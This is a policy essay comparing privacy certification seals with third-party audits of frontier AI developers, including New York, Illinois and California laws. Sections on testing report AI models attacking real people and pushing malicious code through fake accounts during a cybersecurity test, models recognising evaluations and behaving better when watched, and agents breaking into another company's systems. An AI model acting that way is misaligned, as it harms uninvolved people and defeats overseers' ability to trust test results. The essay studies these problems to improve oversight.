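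Few companies have joined, probably because protection from a law is worth little when the government rarely enforces it. If the FTC acted against five of the 6,140 operators each year and each of the five paid $1 million, the average operator's expected penalty would be about $800 a year. Leaving aside legal costs and bad publicity, even complete protection would be worth no more than that. A famous brand attracts more attention and would pay more for protection. That is consistent with Walmart, Verizon and Hershey being on CARU's short list, though large companies are also more likely to have staff who deal with certification.

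The US-EU Safe Harbor gave companies a more immediate benefit, the right to receive personal data from the EU. A European customer could refuse to send data to an American supplier that had no legal basis for receiving it, so membership was valuable even if regulators never fined anyone. Joining was also cheap, because a company declared its own compliance. Thousands of companies joined, and some others wanted the benefit enough to claim membership falsely.

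This protection made member companies harder to challenge. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The regulator declined to investigate, partly because the European Commission had already decided that the Safe Harbor protected data adequately. In October 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that such a decision could not prevent a regulator from examining a complaint, and it struck the arrangement down. The court objected mainly to American surveillance rather than the members' own conduct, but all members, however careful, immediately lost this legal basis for transferring data.

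The GDPR gives certified companies much less protection. Under Article 42(4), a certificate does not reduce a company's responsibility for obeying the law, and regulators keep all their powers. Regulators must take certification into account when they decide on a fine, but a company cannot know in advance how much that will help. This may be one reason GDPR certification has been slow to spread, alongside the long wait for approved schemes. In 2026 the European Data Protection Board issued two opinions that opened certification to companies outside Europe, according to Europrivacy's *Why should non-European DPOs and companies consider a GDPR certification?* (2026). Europrivacy promises these companies simpler data transfers, which may turn out to be a stronger attraction than legal protection.

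### When protection does harm

Legal protection attracts members, but it also makes a wrong certificate more harmful. Suppose 20 companies in an industry are breaking the law and the regulator would catch one in ten. Without legal protection, two of the 20 join a certification scheme. With protection, ten join, and the regulator leaves them alone.

If the certifier catches half the offenders it examines, it and the regulator together catch about six of the 20 with protection, compared with about three without it. But if the certifier catches only one in twenty, protection reduces the total from about 2.1 to 1.5, because several offenders move from a weak regulator to an even weaker certifier. Protection can increase the number of offenders caught only if the certifier is better at finding them than the regulator would have been.

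The example assumes that a certificate protects a company completely, which it does not under COPPA. It also leaves out deterrence. A company that expects its certificate to protect it has less reason to obey the law, so a weak certifier could do more damage than in the example.

Companies can also choose among certifiers. Public Knowledge argues that if every approved program confers the same legal status, companies will tend to pick the least restrictive one, and that most programs therefore do little more than repeat COPPA's own requirements. ESRB, however, says it carries out "regular biannual reviews and random spot checks", more than the yearly review the law requires, although its members get no extra legal protection for being checked more often.

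Another danger is that certifiers may be reluctant to reopen their own decisions. *Walmart Universe of Play* (2023), a letter from the advocacy group Truth in Advertising, states that CARU refused to re-examine a Walmart game on Roblox, a platform popular with children, after the group raised serious concerns. CARU replied that it had already found the game compliant, and it may have been right. But a certifier that reopens a case may have to admit a mistake, and the member also has a reason to resist because the certificate has legal value. Whoever grants legal protection should therefore let someone other than the original certifier hear such complaints.

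### Getting AI developers audited

A frontier developer would weigh these costs and benefits differently from a small Japanese firm. The largest developers can afford an audit, so they are probably deterred mainly by the risk that it would reveal a problem. Suppose an audit would bring a developer $20 million in extra profit but had a 5% chance of revealing a problem that delayed a new model and cost $1 billion. The expected loss of $50 million exceeds the gain, so the developer would decline. A developer with better safety practices would expect a smaller chance of delay and might agree, so when strict audits are voluntary, the developers that most need one are the least likely to have it.

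The best argument for a legal mandate is that it reaches developers that have something to hide. It would also apply to so few companies that a government could easily check whether each had been audited. The privacy seals showed how little a voluntary approach can achieve, since most busy American websites had no seal even when the FTC was considering whether to ask Congress for a law.

The best argument against a mandate is that companies forced to buy audits may not want good ones. Gujarat's polluting plants had to buy yearly audits, and many bought false ones. A mandate can also create more work than competent auditors can do. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) studied audits in food safety, biofuels and data privacy and concluded that governments should not assume there will be enough competent auditors. If auditors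 are scarce, a government may feel pressure to approve weak ones. CDEI wants accreditation to ensure quality without keeping out new firms that might have better techniques. This is easier if the mandate starts with a handful of developers and expands as more auditors qualify.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a commissioner order a company to hire an independent auditor only if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Targeted audits are cheaper and focus scarce experts on the most likely problems. But outsiders rarely have grounds for suspicion before something goes wrong, especially when the evidence is inside the company. Faveri and Auld suggest that AI audits may at first be needed as much to make companies transparent as to enforce rules. Orders based on suspicion would work best as a supplement to yearly audits.

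Procurement could encourage developers to do more than the law requires. A government department or a bank can demand a higher assurance level without waiting for legislation, including from foreign developers. One audit can also replace separate checks by many customers. A Japanese information services company told JIPDEC that some of its clients had simplified their audits of it or visited less often because it held the PrivacyMark.

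However, a procurement requirement only works if the buyer is willing to go elsewhere. A city can choose among many certified printing firms, but if no developer of the most capable models has the required audit, a government that needs one of those models will probably waive the requirement. Customers mainly care about the product they are buying and may not ask about more dangerous models that a developer uses internally. A company that needs a certificate only to enter a tender may look for the cheapest one. Some Japanese authorities specify the standard that bidders must meet instead of naming the PrivacyMark. Buyers of AI could also specify the scope and assurance level of the audit.

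Insurance works similarly if insurers charge audited developers less. An insurer that has to pay out after a bad audit has a strong reason to stop trusting that auditor, and few other customers do. But insurers set prices using past claims, and frontier AI has no long record of losses to show how much audits reduce them. Discounts could therefore reward developers for holding a certificate before anyone knows whether certified developers are safer.

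Legal protection is the riskiest of these incentives. A wrong certificate could shield a developer from investigation over a model capable of causing a catastrophe. The best argument for protection is that developers would be more open with auditors if they did not fear that every finding would become evidence in a lawsuit. That fear might also lead them to avoid recording problems, so audits would reveal less. But a mandate already secures developers' participation, and a law can require them to answer auditors' questions, so the public would give up some legal remedies for cooperation it could demand anyway.

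Protection is especially dangerous when it covers more than the auditor examined. Faveri and Auld cite the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which killed 1,134 workers. An auditor had checked the facility against a code of conduct on working conditions, but the code did not cover the building's structural safety. An AI audit could have a similar gap if it tested a model's answers about biological weapons but not its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A certificate from that audit should not give the developer a defence after a cyberattack.

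A mandate for the largest developers, with procurement rules that reward stricter audits, would avoid most of these dangers. A legislature that also wants to encourage openness could follow the GDPR and let regulators reduce a fine without limiting their power to investigate. The reduction should apply only to problems that the developer disclosed to its auditor and fixed promptly, and a developer that misled its auditor should lose the reduction. Victims' claims for compensation should not be affected.

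## How far the comparison with AI developers holds

A legal mandate can make sure that AI developers undergo audits. The privacy record is a reason to worry about those audits only if the two cases are similar enough, which makes the worry an argument by analogy:

1. Privacy certification mostly failed.
2. It failed because companies paid their certifiers, certifiers checked little and rarely punished anyone, and governments supervised certifiers poorly.
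3. Audits of AI developers share these conditions.
4. AI audits will therefore mostly fail too, unless someone designs them differently.

### The case for privacy programs

BBB National Programs, which runs the CARU program for children's websites, sees privacy certification as a model for AI. In the organization's *Creating a Uniform Approach to AI Accountability* (2023), its director of privacy initiatives, Divya Sridhar, describes privacy law as an area "where accountability programs flourish" and recommends that newer fields learn from CARU's program and the Cross-Border Privacy Rules. She argues mainly that governments have too few people to examine every company's practices, so trusted private bodies can do some of the work.

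Sridhar also lists what a mature scheme needs: consistent standards, public reporting, clear responsibilities, independent review with the option of referral to a regulator, official recognition, and strict criteria for reviewers. TRUSTe's critics could accept every item but would disagree with her about how many existing programs meet the list, and she gives no figures comparing certified companies with uncertified ones. BBB National Programs also has an interest in the answer. In its 2024 application to remain an accountability agent, it described itself as an organisation that "provides membership benefits to its for-profit members".

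The defenders are right that a certification scheme doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. A certifier that catches one bad company in ten is better than no certifier, as long as its seal does not make customers less careful. TRUSTe's website seal arguably failed even this lower standard, since Edelman found that sites with the seal were riskier than sites without it. BBBOnLine and Japan's PrivacyMark were probably better than no certification.

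What would have happened without the seals is less clear. If the alternative was a federal privacy law, the seals did damage by helping to delay it. But Congress did not pass one even when the FTC asked for it in 2000, so the alternative may have been no protection at all. The seals also do not explain much of the spread of privacy notices in the late 1990s. By early 2000 most busy American websites had a notice but few had a seal, so the threat of legislation is a more likely cause.

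The evidence therefore suggests that privacy certification only partly failed. Most schemes did not give the public a reliable way to tell good companies from bad ones, though some improved their members' behaviour or at least recorded their mistakes.

### How well the causes are established

The best evidence that payment distorts audits comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat. That experiment did not concern privacy, and it tested several reforms together. BBBOnLine was stricter than TRUSTe although both charged their members, and Coupang kept its certificate under the Korean scheme even though that scheme had official backing. These cases suggest that a single weakness, such as charging members, does not guarantee that a scheme will fail, and that fixing only one weakness may not be enough for it to succeed.

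The argument also leaves out that the people harmed could seldom tell what had happened, so few of them put pressure on the certifier. This cause partly applies to AI audits too.

### How AI developers differ from websites

AI developers, like websites, have usually been able to influence the people who examine them, even without paying. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation relied on access to the model and on "some information provided by Anthropic". Nothing suggests that Anthropic's edits changed the conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

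Some assessors depend less on developers. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would not threaten its existence. An assessor in that position can speak more freely, although it may also have less access.

In other respects the two cases differ a good deal.

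| Feature | Websites with privacy seals | Frontier developers | Effect on auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands | A handful, all well known | Easier to supervise, but harder to evaluate with statistics |
| Relying parties | Mostly shoppers | Also regulators, insurers and large customers | Easier |
| Harms | Common and mostly small | Rare and possibly catastrophic | Harder |
| Evidence | Outsiders can observe some of it | Mostly secret | Harder |
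| Pace of change | Moderate | New models several times a year | Harder |
| Measure of quality | Imperfect, but countable | None that experts agree on | Harder |

The small number of developers lets a supervisor look closely at every audit, but it rules out a study like Edelman's. Suppose that three of six developers hold a certificate, and that those three turn out to be untrustworthy while the other three are sound. This is the worst possible result for the certifier, but a certifier that chose three developers at random would still produce a split this extreme, in either direction, one time in ten. Where the law requires every developer to be audited, there is no uncertified group for comparison.

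When harms are rare, a clean record is also weak evidence of good auditing. Suppose good auditing keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% per developer, and bad auditing lets it rise to 3%. Six developers would have a 74% chance of avoiding catastrophe for five years with good auditors and a 40% chance with bad ones. Smaller incidents happen more often and could be stronger evidence, if developers have to report them.

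Expert readers help only if they can see the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) reports two sceptics' reactions. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She also says embedding evaluators is likely to lead to "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who share an office and Friday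 drinks with staff will find it hard to criticise them.

Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. This conflicts with the need to keep auditors separate from the company. An auditor could interview staff whenever it wanted while keeping its own office, and someone outside the company could rule on disputed redactions.

Audit findings go out of date sooner when the technology changes quickly. CDEI describes the same problem in cybersecurity, where more detailed certificates generally have to expire sooner. METR's conclusions about Mythos 5.2 dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power are straining evaluators.

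Some problems also appear only after the scheduled tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, emerged during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review. The institute says permission to use such models should come up for renewal repeatedly. An annual audit would fit that approach only if the auditor also examined what had happened since the previous audit.

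The lack of an agreed measure may be the hardest difference to overcome. SiteAdvisor could count the emails that followed a sign-up. Auditors have no similar count for how close a model is to causing a catastrophe, and Krywko writes that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a supervisor would struggle to tell whether an auditor was lenient or was using a different but defensible method.

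Testing an AI model can also be dangerous. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring. A privacy certifier that visited a website took no comparable risk. Auditors of AI developers will need security good enough to contain the models they test, which will exclude some small firms.

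### Models that recognise tests

A dishonest website owner could in theory have shown inspectors a version of the site with better privacy practices, but would have had to arrange it. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, without anyone arranging it. The audit can then mislead people even if the developer and the auditor are both honest.

AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

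The model may have raised the possibility that it was in a test and then dismissed it, so the 96% figure does not show that it reached that conclusion or behaved differently in 96% of runs. The figure also covers a single test and does not measure how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If the thought occurs nearly all the time, it does little to distinguish tests from real use.

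Anthropic's own measurements address behaviour more directly but do not settle the question. Anthropic searched the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, and found fairly strong signs in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for its Opus 5.5 model. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its safety case that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

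The uncertainty matters because newer models have behaved better in tests than Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the tests explains this. In separate research, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company.

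A test could become much less informative if models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time, so the safe model is about 3.2 times as likely to pass. If the unsafe model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does, its pass rate rises to 86%. The safe model is then only 1.1 times as likely to pass, so the auditor learns almost nothing from a pass. A failure remains more informative, because the unsafe model still fails nearly three times as often as the safe one.

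Auditors should take bad behaviour seriously even when the model appears to think the situation is unreal. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after recreating the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

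A good result needs support from other evidence. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling real conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". An auditor could sample real conversations and run tests, and could also present the same task once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work to measure the difference. This comparison works only if the model does not detect that the second version is a test.

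Much of an audit, such as the review of records and release decisions, does not depend on the model's behaviour. This favours audits at the higher AI Assurance Levels, which cover the company as well as its model.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The closest test of mandatory AI audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or selects job applicants. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

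For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as if they were looking for work, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have posted an audit where the students could not find it. Employers could also decide for themselves that the law did not apply to them. It covers software that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment, so two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how much weight each gives to the scores.

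The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. The city kept no central register of audits. Its consumer protection department relied on complaints and, according to Wright and colleagues, had no power to start investigations on its own. Applicants were unlikely to complain about software they did not know an employer was using. Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits, since a bad result could help someone sue them for discrimination.

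Published audits also had problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The law sets no pass mark, but auditors commonly apply a rule of thumb from American employment regulation. Under this rule, it is a warning sign if women advance at less than 0.8 times the men's rate, for example if 50 of 100 men advance but fewer than 40 of 100 women do.

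Missing data can make the ratio of women's to men's selection rates look higher than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women, 15 of whom advanced, the true ratio would be 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 after allowing for missing data.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found 17 potential violations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* and *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The difference suggests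 that employers having no tools to audit does not fully explain Wright and colleagues' low count.

Local Law 144 supports the claim that AI audits can have the same weaknesses as privacy seals, even when the audits are compulsory. New York City relied on complaints, as TRUSTe had, and let companies decide whether the rules covered them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

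The law is a weaker guide to frontier AI in other ways. It applies to a huge number of employers, most of which rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see how the software works. A frontier developer builds its own models and can give an auditor access to them. A law could also define frontier developers by a measurable threshold, such as the computing power used for training, and a regulator could publish a list of them. It would be a mistake to let developers decide which of their models the law covers.

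### Inspection, liability and insurance

A government could avoid some of the weaknesses of private audits by inspecting developers itself. Its inspectors would not depend on a developer's fees or, if they had a legal right of access, on its goodwill. They could also use classified information, such as information about biological weapons, that a private firm may not be allowed to see. Public inspection is far more practical for AI developers than it would have been for websites, because there are so few developers to inspect.

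But public bodies fail too, as the FTC's slow response to TRUSTe and New York City's weak enforcement show. Governments must compete with AI companies for specialists, and inspectors can come under political pressure, just as supervisors of auditors can. Inspectors face the same technical difficulties as private auditors, since models can recognise government tests and AISI lost control of its own test.

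Liability gives developers a reason to be careful even if no one designs an audit. A developer that must pay for the damage it causes will look for dangers that are not on any checklist. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $500 million to society, but it saves the developer only $50 million in expected damages, so the developer will not spend more than that. Victims may also struggle to prove which model caused the harm.

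Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available to victims and make developers pay for risk before a disaster happens. However, insurers would probably rely on audits to set prices, and a court deciding whether a developer had been careless would want similar evidence, so liability and insurance would increase the demand for good audits rather than replace them.

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that transformative technologies eventually acquire inspectors, auditors, standards bodies, insurers and regulators, all separate from the companies that build them. The European think tank interface likewise recommends building a private market for AI assessments while expanding governments' ability to do their own. Private auditors could do the long examination of a company's records and procedures, which takes the most staff, and government inspectors could handle repeat checks and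 tests that need classified information.

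## What Illinois and California now require

Illinois and California both rely on private auditors rather than government inspectors. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor but has few rules about who the auditor can be. California has detailed rules for auditors but does not require any developer to hire one.

### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027 and requires yearly audits from January 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, California and New York already had transparency rules for large developers, but Illinois is the first state to also require an audit.

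The other two states, New York and California, had considered requiring an audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. A draft of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, also required a yearly audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

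Illinois's audit requirement applies to a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A company that newly meets both conditions has 90 days before the requirement applies.

These thresholds are much clearer than the one in New York City's law on hiring software. From 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will publish a list of those that have filed. New York City had no such list. Anyone can compare the Illinois list with the audit reports on developers' websites to see which developers have not published one.

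Some dangerous models could still go unaudited. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would be exempt even if its model was among the most capable, although it would have to report serious incidents. The state may also have to rely on a company's own figure for how much computing power it used, since developers do not always publish this.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

Section 10(d) of the Act requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor therefore has to check the duties in Section 10:

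- The developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework".
- It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
- When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments.
- It must send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
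- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

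The safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and manages the risks of internal use. This list prevents a developer from leaving out a topic, but it sets no minimum level of safety. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and it chooses its own thresholds for when a capability is dangerous. The auditor therefore mostly measures the developer against its own promises, as PwC did with Facebook. The Act also penalises a developer for breaking its framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less.

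The ban on misleading statements could lead an auditor to check more than whether a developer followed its framework. A developer that publicly describes a model as posing little biological risk, while its own tests suggest otherwise, could violate Section 10 even if it followed every procedure in that framework. However, the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and auditors may hesitate to decide what was reasonable.

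The 30-day rule on changes also leaves a gap. A developer that weakens its framework must disclose the change, but the rule appears to let it release a model the next day and tell the public a month later. The auditor could still report this sequence if it checked the dates.

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally. But Section 10(d) is narrower if read literally, because the duty to report serious incidents is in Section 15. An auditor would see how the framework deals with incidents, one of the ten topics, but would not necessarily check whether the developer had reported them all to the state.

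### Access and independence

The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This improves on voluntary evaluations, but the Act does not mention running tests on a model or interviewing staff. A developer might argue that "materials" means only documents, and the audit could then consist mostly of reading policies rather than testing systems.

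The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but there are no agreed standards for frontier AI yet. It also sets no minimum assurance level. An auditor who spent months repeating the developer's tests and one who spent a few weeks reading its files might both satisfy the law.

To protect its secrets, a developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for model weights, but if a developer applied them to everything, the auditor might leave with too few records for anyone else to check its work. The Act requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but does not require the auditor to keep its working papers.

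Employees who talk to the auditor may not be protected from retaliation. The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues, but it does not list outside auditors. A dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers could therefore arise during a compulsory audit, and the employee might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

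Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell advice to a developer it audits. The Act sets no waiting period for former employees. It also does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client or, unlike Gujarat's old rules, how long an auditor may keep the same client.

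### What the public and the state can read

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviations and, where appropriate, recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, name the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

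Reports with these contents would have made PwC's work on Facebook much easier to judge. Readers will be able to tell whether an auditor relied on documents, and a named person must take responsibility. The word "substantially" leaves room for leniency, but an auditor that passes a developer must still describe any material deviations.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can.

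However, the developer makes the redactions, and the state cannot easily check them. The developer sends the redacted report to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Either may ask for access to the report, but the Act subjects this access to the same redactions. Legislators evidently thought the state might sometimes obtain unredacted reports and auditors' working papers, because another provision exempts any the state holds from public records requests. Yet the Act creates no routine way to obtain them. The Attorney General might get them in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

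The Illinois General Assembly also didn't require auditors to report serious problems as soon as they find them. An auditor who discovered a skipped safety test shortly before a release could wait and include it in the yearly report. The developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a skipped test doesn't count as a critical safety incident, and the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury or causes harm on a catastrophic scale. A break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, if it injured nobody, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

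No Illinois body approves auditors before they start, inspects their files or bars those who do bad work. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier AI safety, but the developer is the first to decide whether an auditor qualifies. The Attorney General could argue in court that an incompetent audit did not meet the law's requirements. The penalty would then fall on the developer, since the Act sets none for the auditor.

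### Penalties of minutes of revenue

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, making a misleading statement and not following the developer's own framework. Nobody else can sue under the Act, although victims keep their rights under other laws.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $7.7 million an hour, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The maximum penalty for a first violation equals less than eight minutes of that revenue, and the maximum for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but a penalty of this size would still hardly affect a decision about releasing a model. If waiting a week to complete a required test cost Anthropic just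 1% of that week's revenue, the delay would cost about $13 million, so skipping the test would be cheaper even if the company was certain to pay the maximum for a repeat violation.

The first penalty is also about as large as the lowest estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, so a developer could in theory save money by skipping its first thorough audit and paying the fine.

Penalties could add up because the Act caps them per violation and does not explain how to count violations. If the Attorney General proved a hundred violations, the total could approach $300 million. Publicity might matter more than the fine, since customers and investors would notice that a well-known developer had no audit. This would deter a developer from openly refusing an audit, but would do less to deter violations that an auditor might miss or a redaction might hide.

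### California's independent verification organizations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a form of accreditation for AI auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which differs a good deal from the July version. That version would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and one for going well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and no official standards of either kind.

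California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO). Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether each applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and remains outside the control of the companies it assesses.

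An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but the payment terms cannot depend on the result. The company can still choose which IVO to hire. A market rate may also be too low if the market rewards cheap audits, as it did in Gujarat.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, missing documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list covers most of what went wrong with TRUSTe. But SB 813 does not require the agency to inspect an IVO's files or repeat any of its tests, although the agency would find many of these problems by doing so.

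Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes to its governance, funding and application details. It does not have to name its clients, describe its findings or list complaints. The FTC now requires more from certifiers of children's websites.

The law does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not in itself create liability. The agency must state prominently that publishing its criteria does not recommend or endorse any AI system. Customers may still read "designated by California" as a sign that the state approves of whatever an IVO has passed.

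If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer could use the audit as evidence that it was careful, and the victim could reply that the auditor never examined the feature that caused the harm. This rule avoids the main danger of a legal safe harbor, but it also makes the legal benefit of an audit uncertain, so that benefit may persuade few developers to volunteer.

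### The auditor registry

The second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must first register with the Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

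To register, an auditor provides its contact details, its qualifications and a description of its services and procedures, and pays a yearly fee. The agency then issues a number that the auditor must display in its advertising. Registration differs from accreditation because the law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence. The public registry must include a disclosure that registration is not an endorsement.

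Registered auditors have substantial duties. They may not audit their own work or accept a job with a company while auditing it. They may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the matter being examined. They must keep the evidence behind their conclusions for at least ten years.

The report must state the audit's scope, any matters within that scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. It must also suggest remedies for each deficiency where appropriate.

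The auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. This is a serious weakness because the agency's investigations start with a complaint. A company that receives a lenient report has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see it. Useful complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

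Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of AB 1405's detailed rules on independence and reports, as long as their reports address the required subjects. The accountancy board, rather than the agency, investigates them. The board's oversight may be stricter in some respects, because it can discipline accountants, whose careers depend on a licence. But the profession's standards include the rules for attestations, the type of audit that let Facebook's management choose the criteria for its own audit. The agency can adopt further regulations, and a rule on who selects the criteria would be a good first one.

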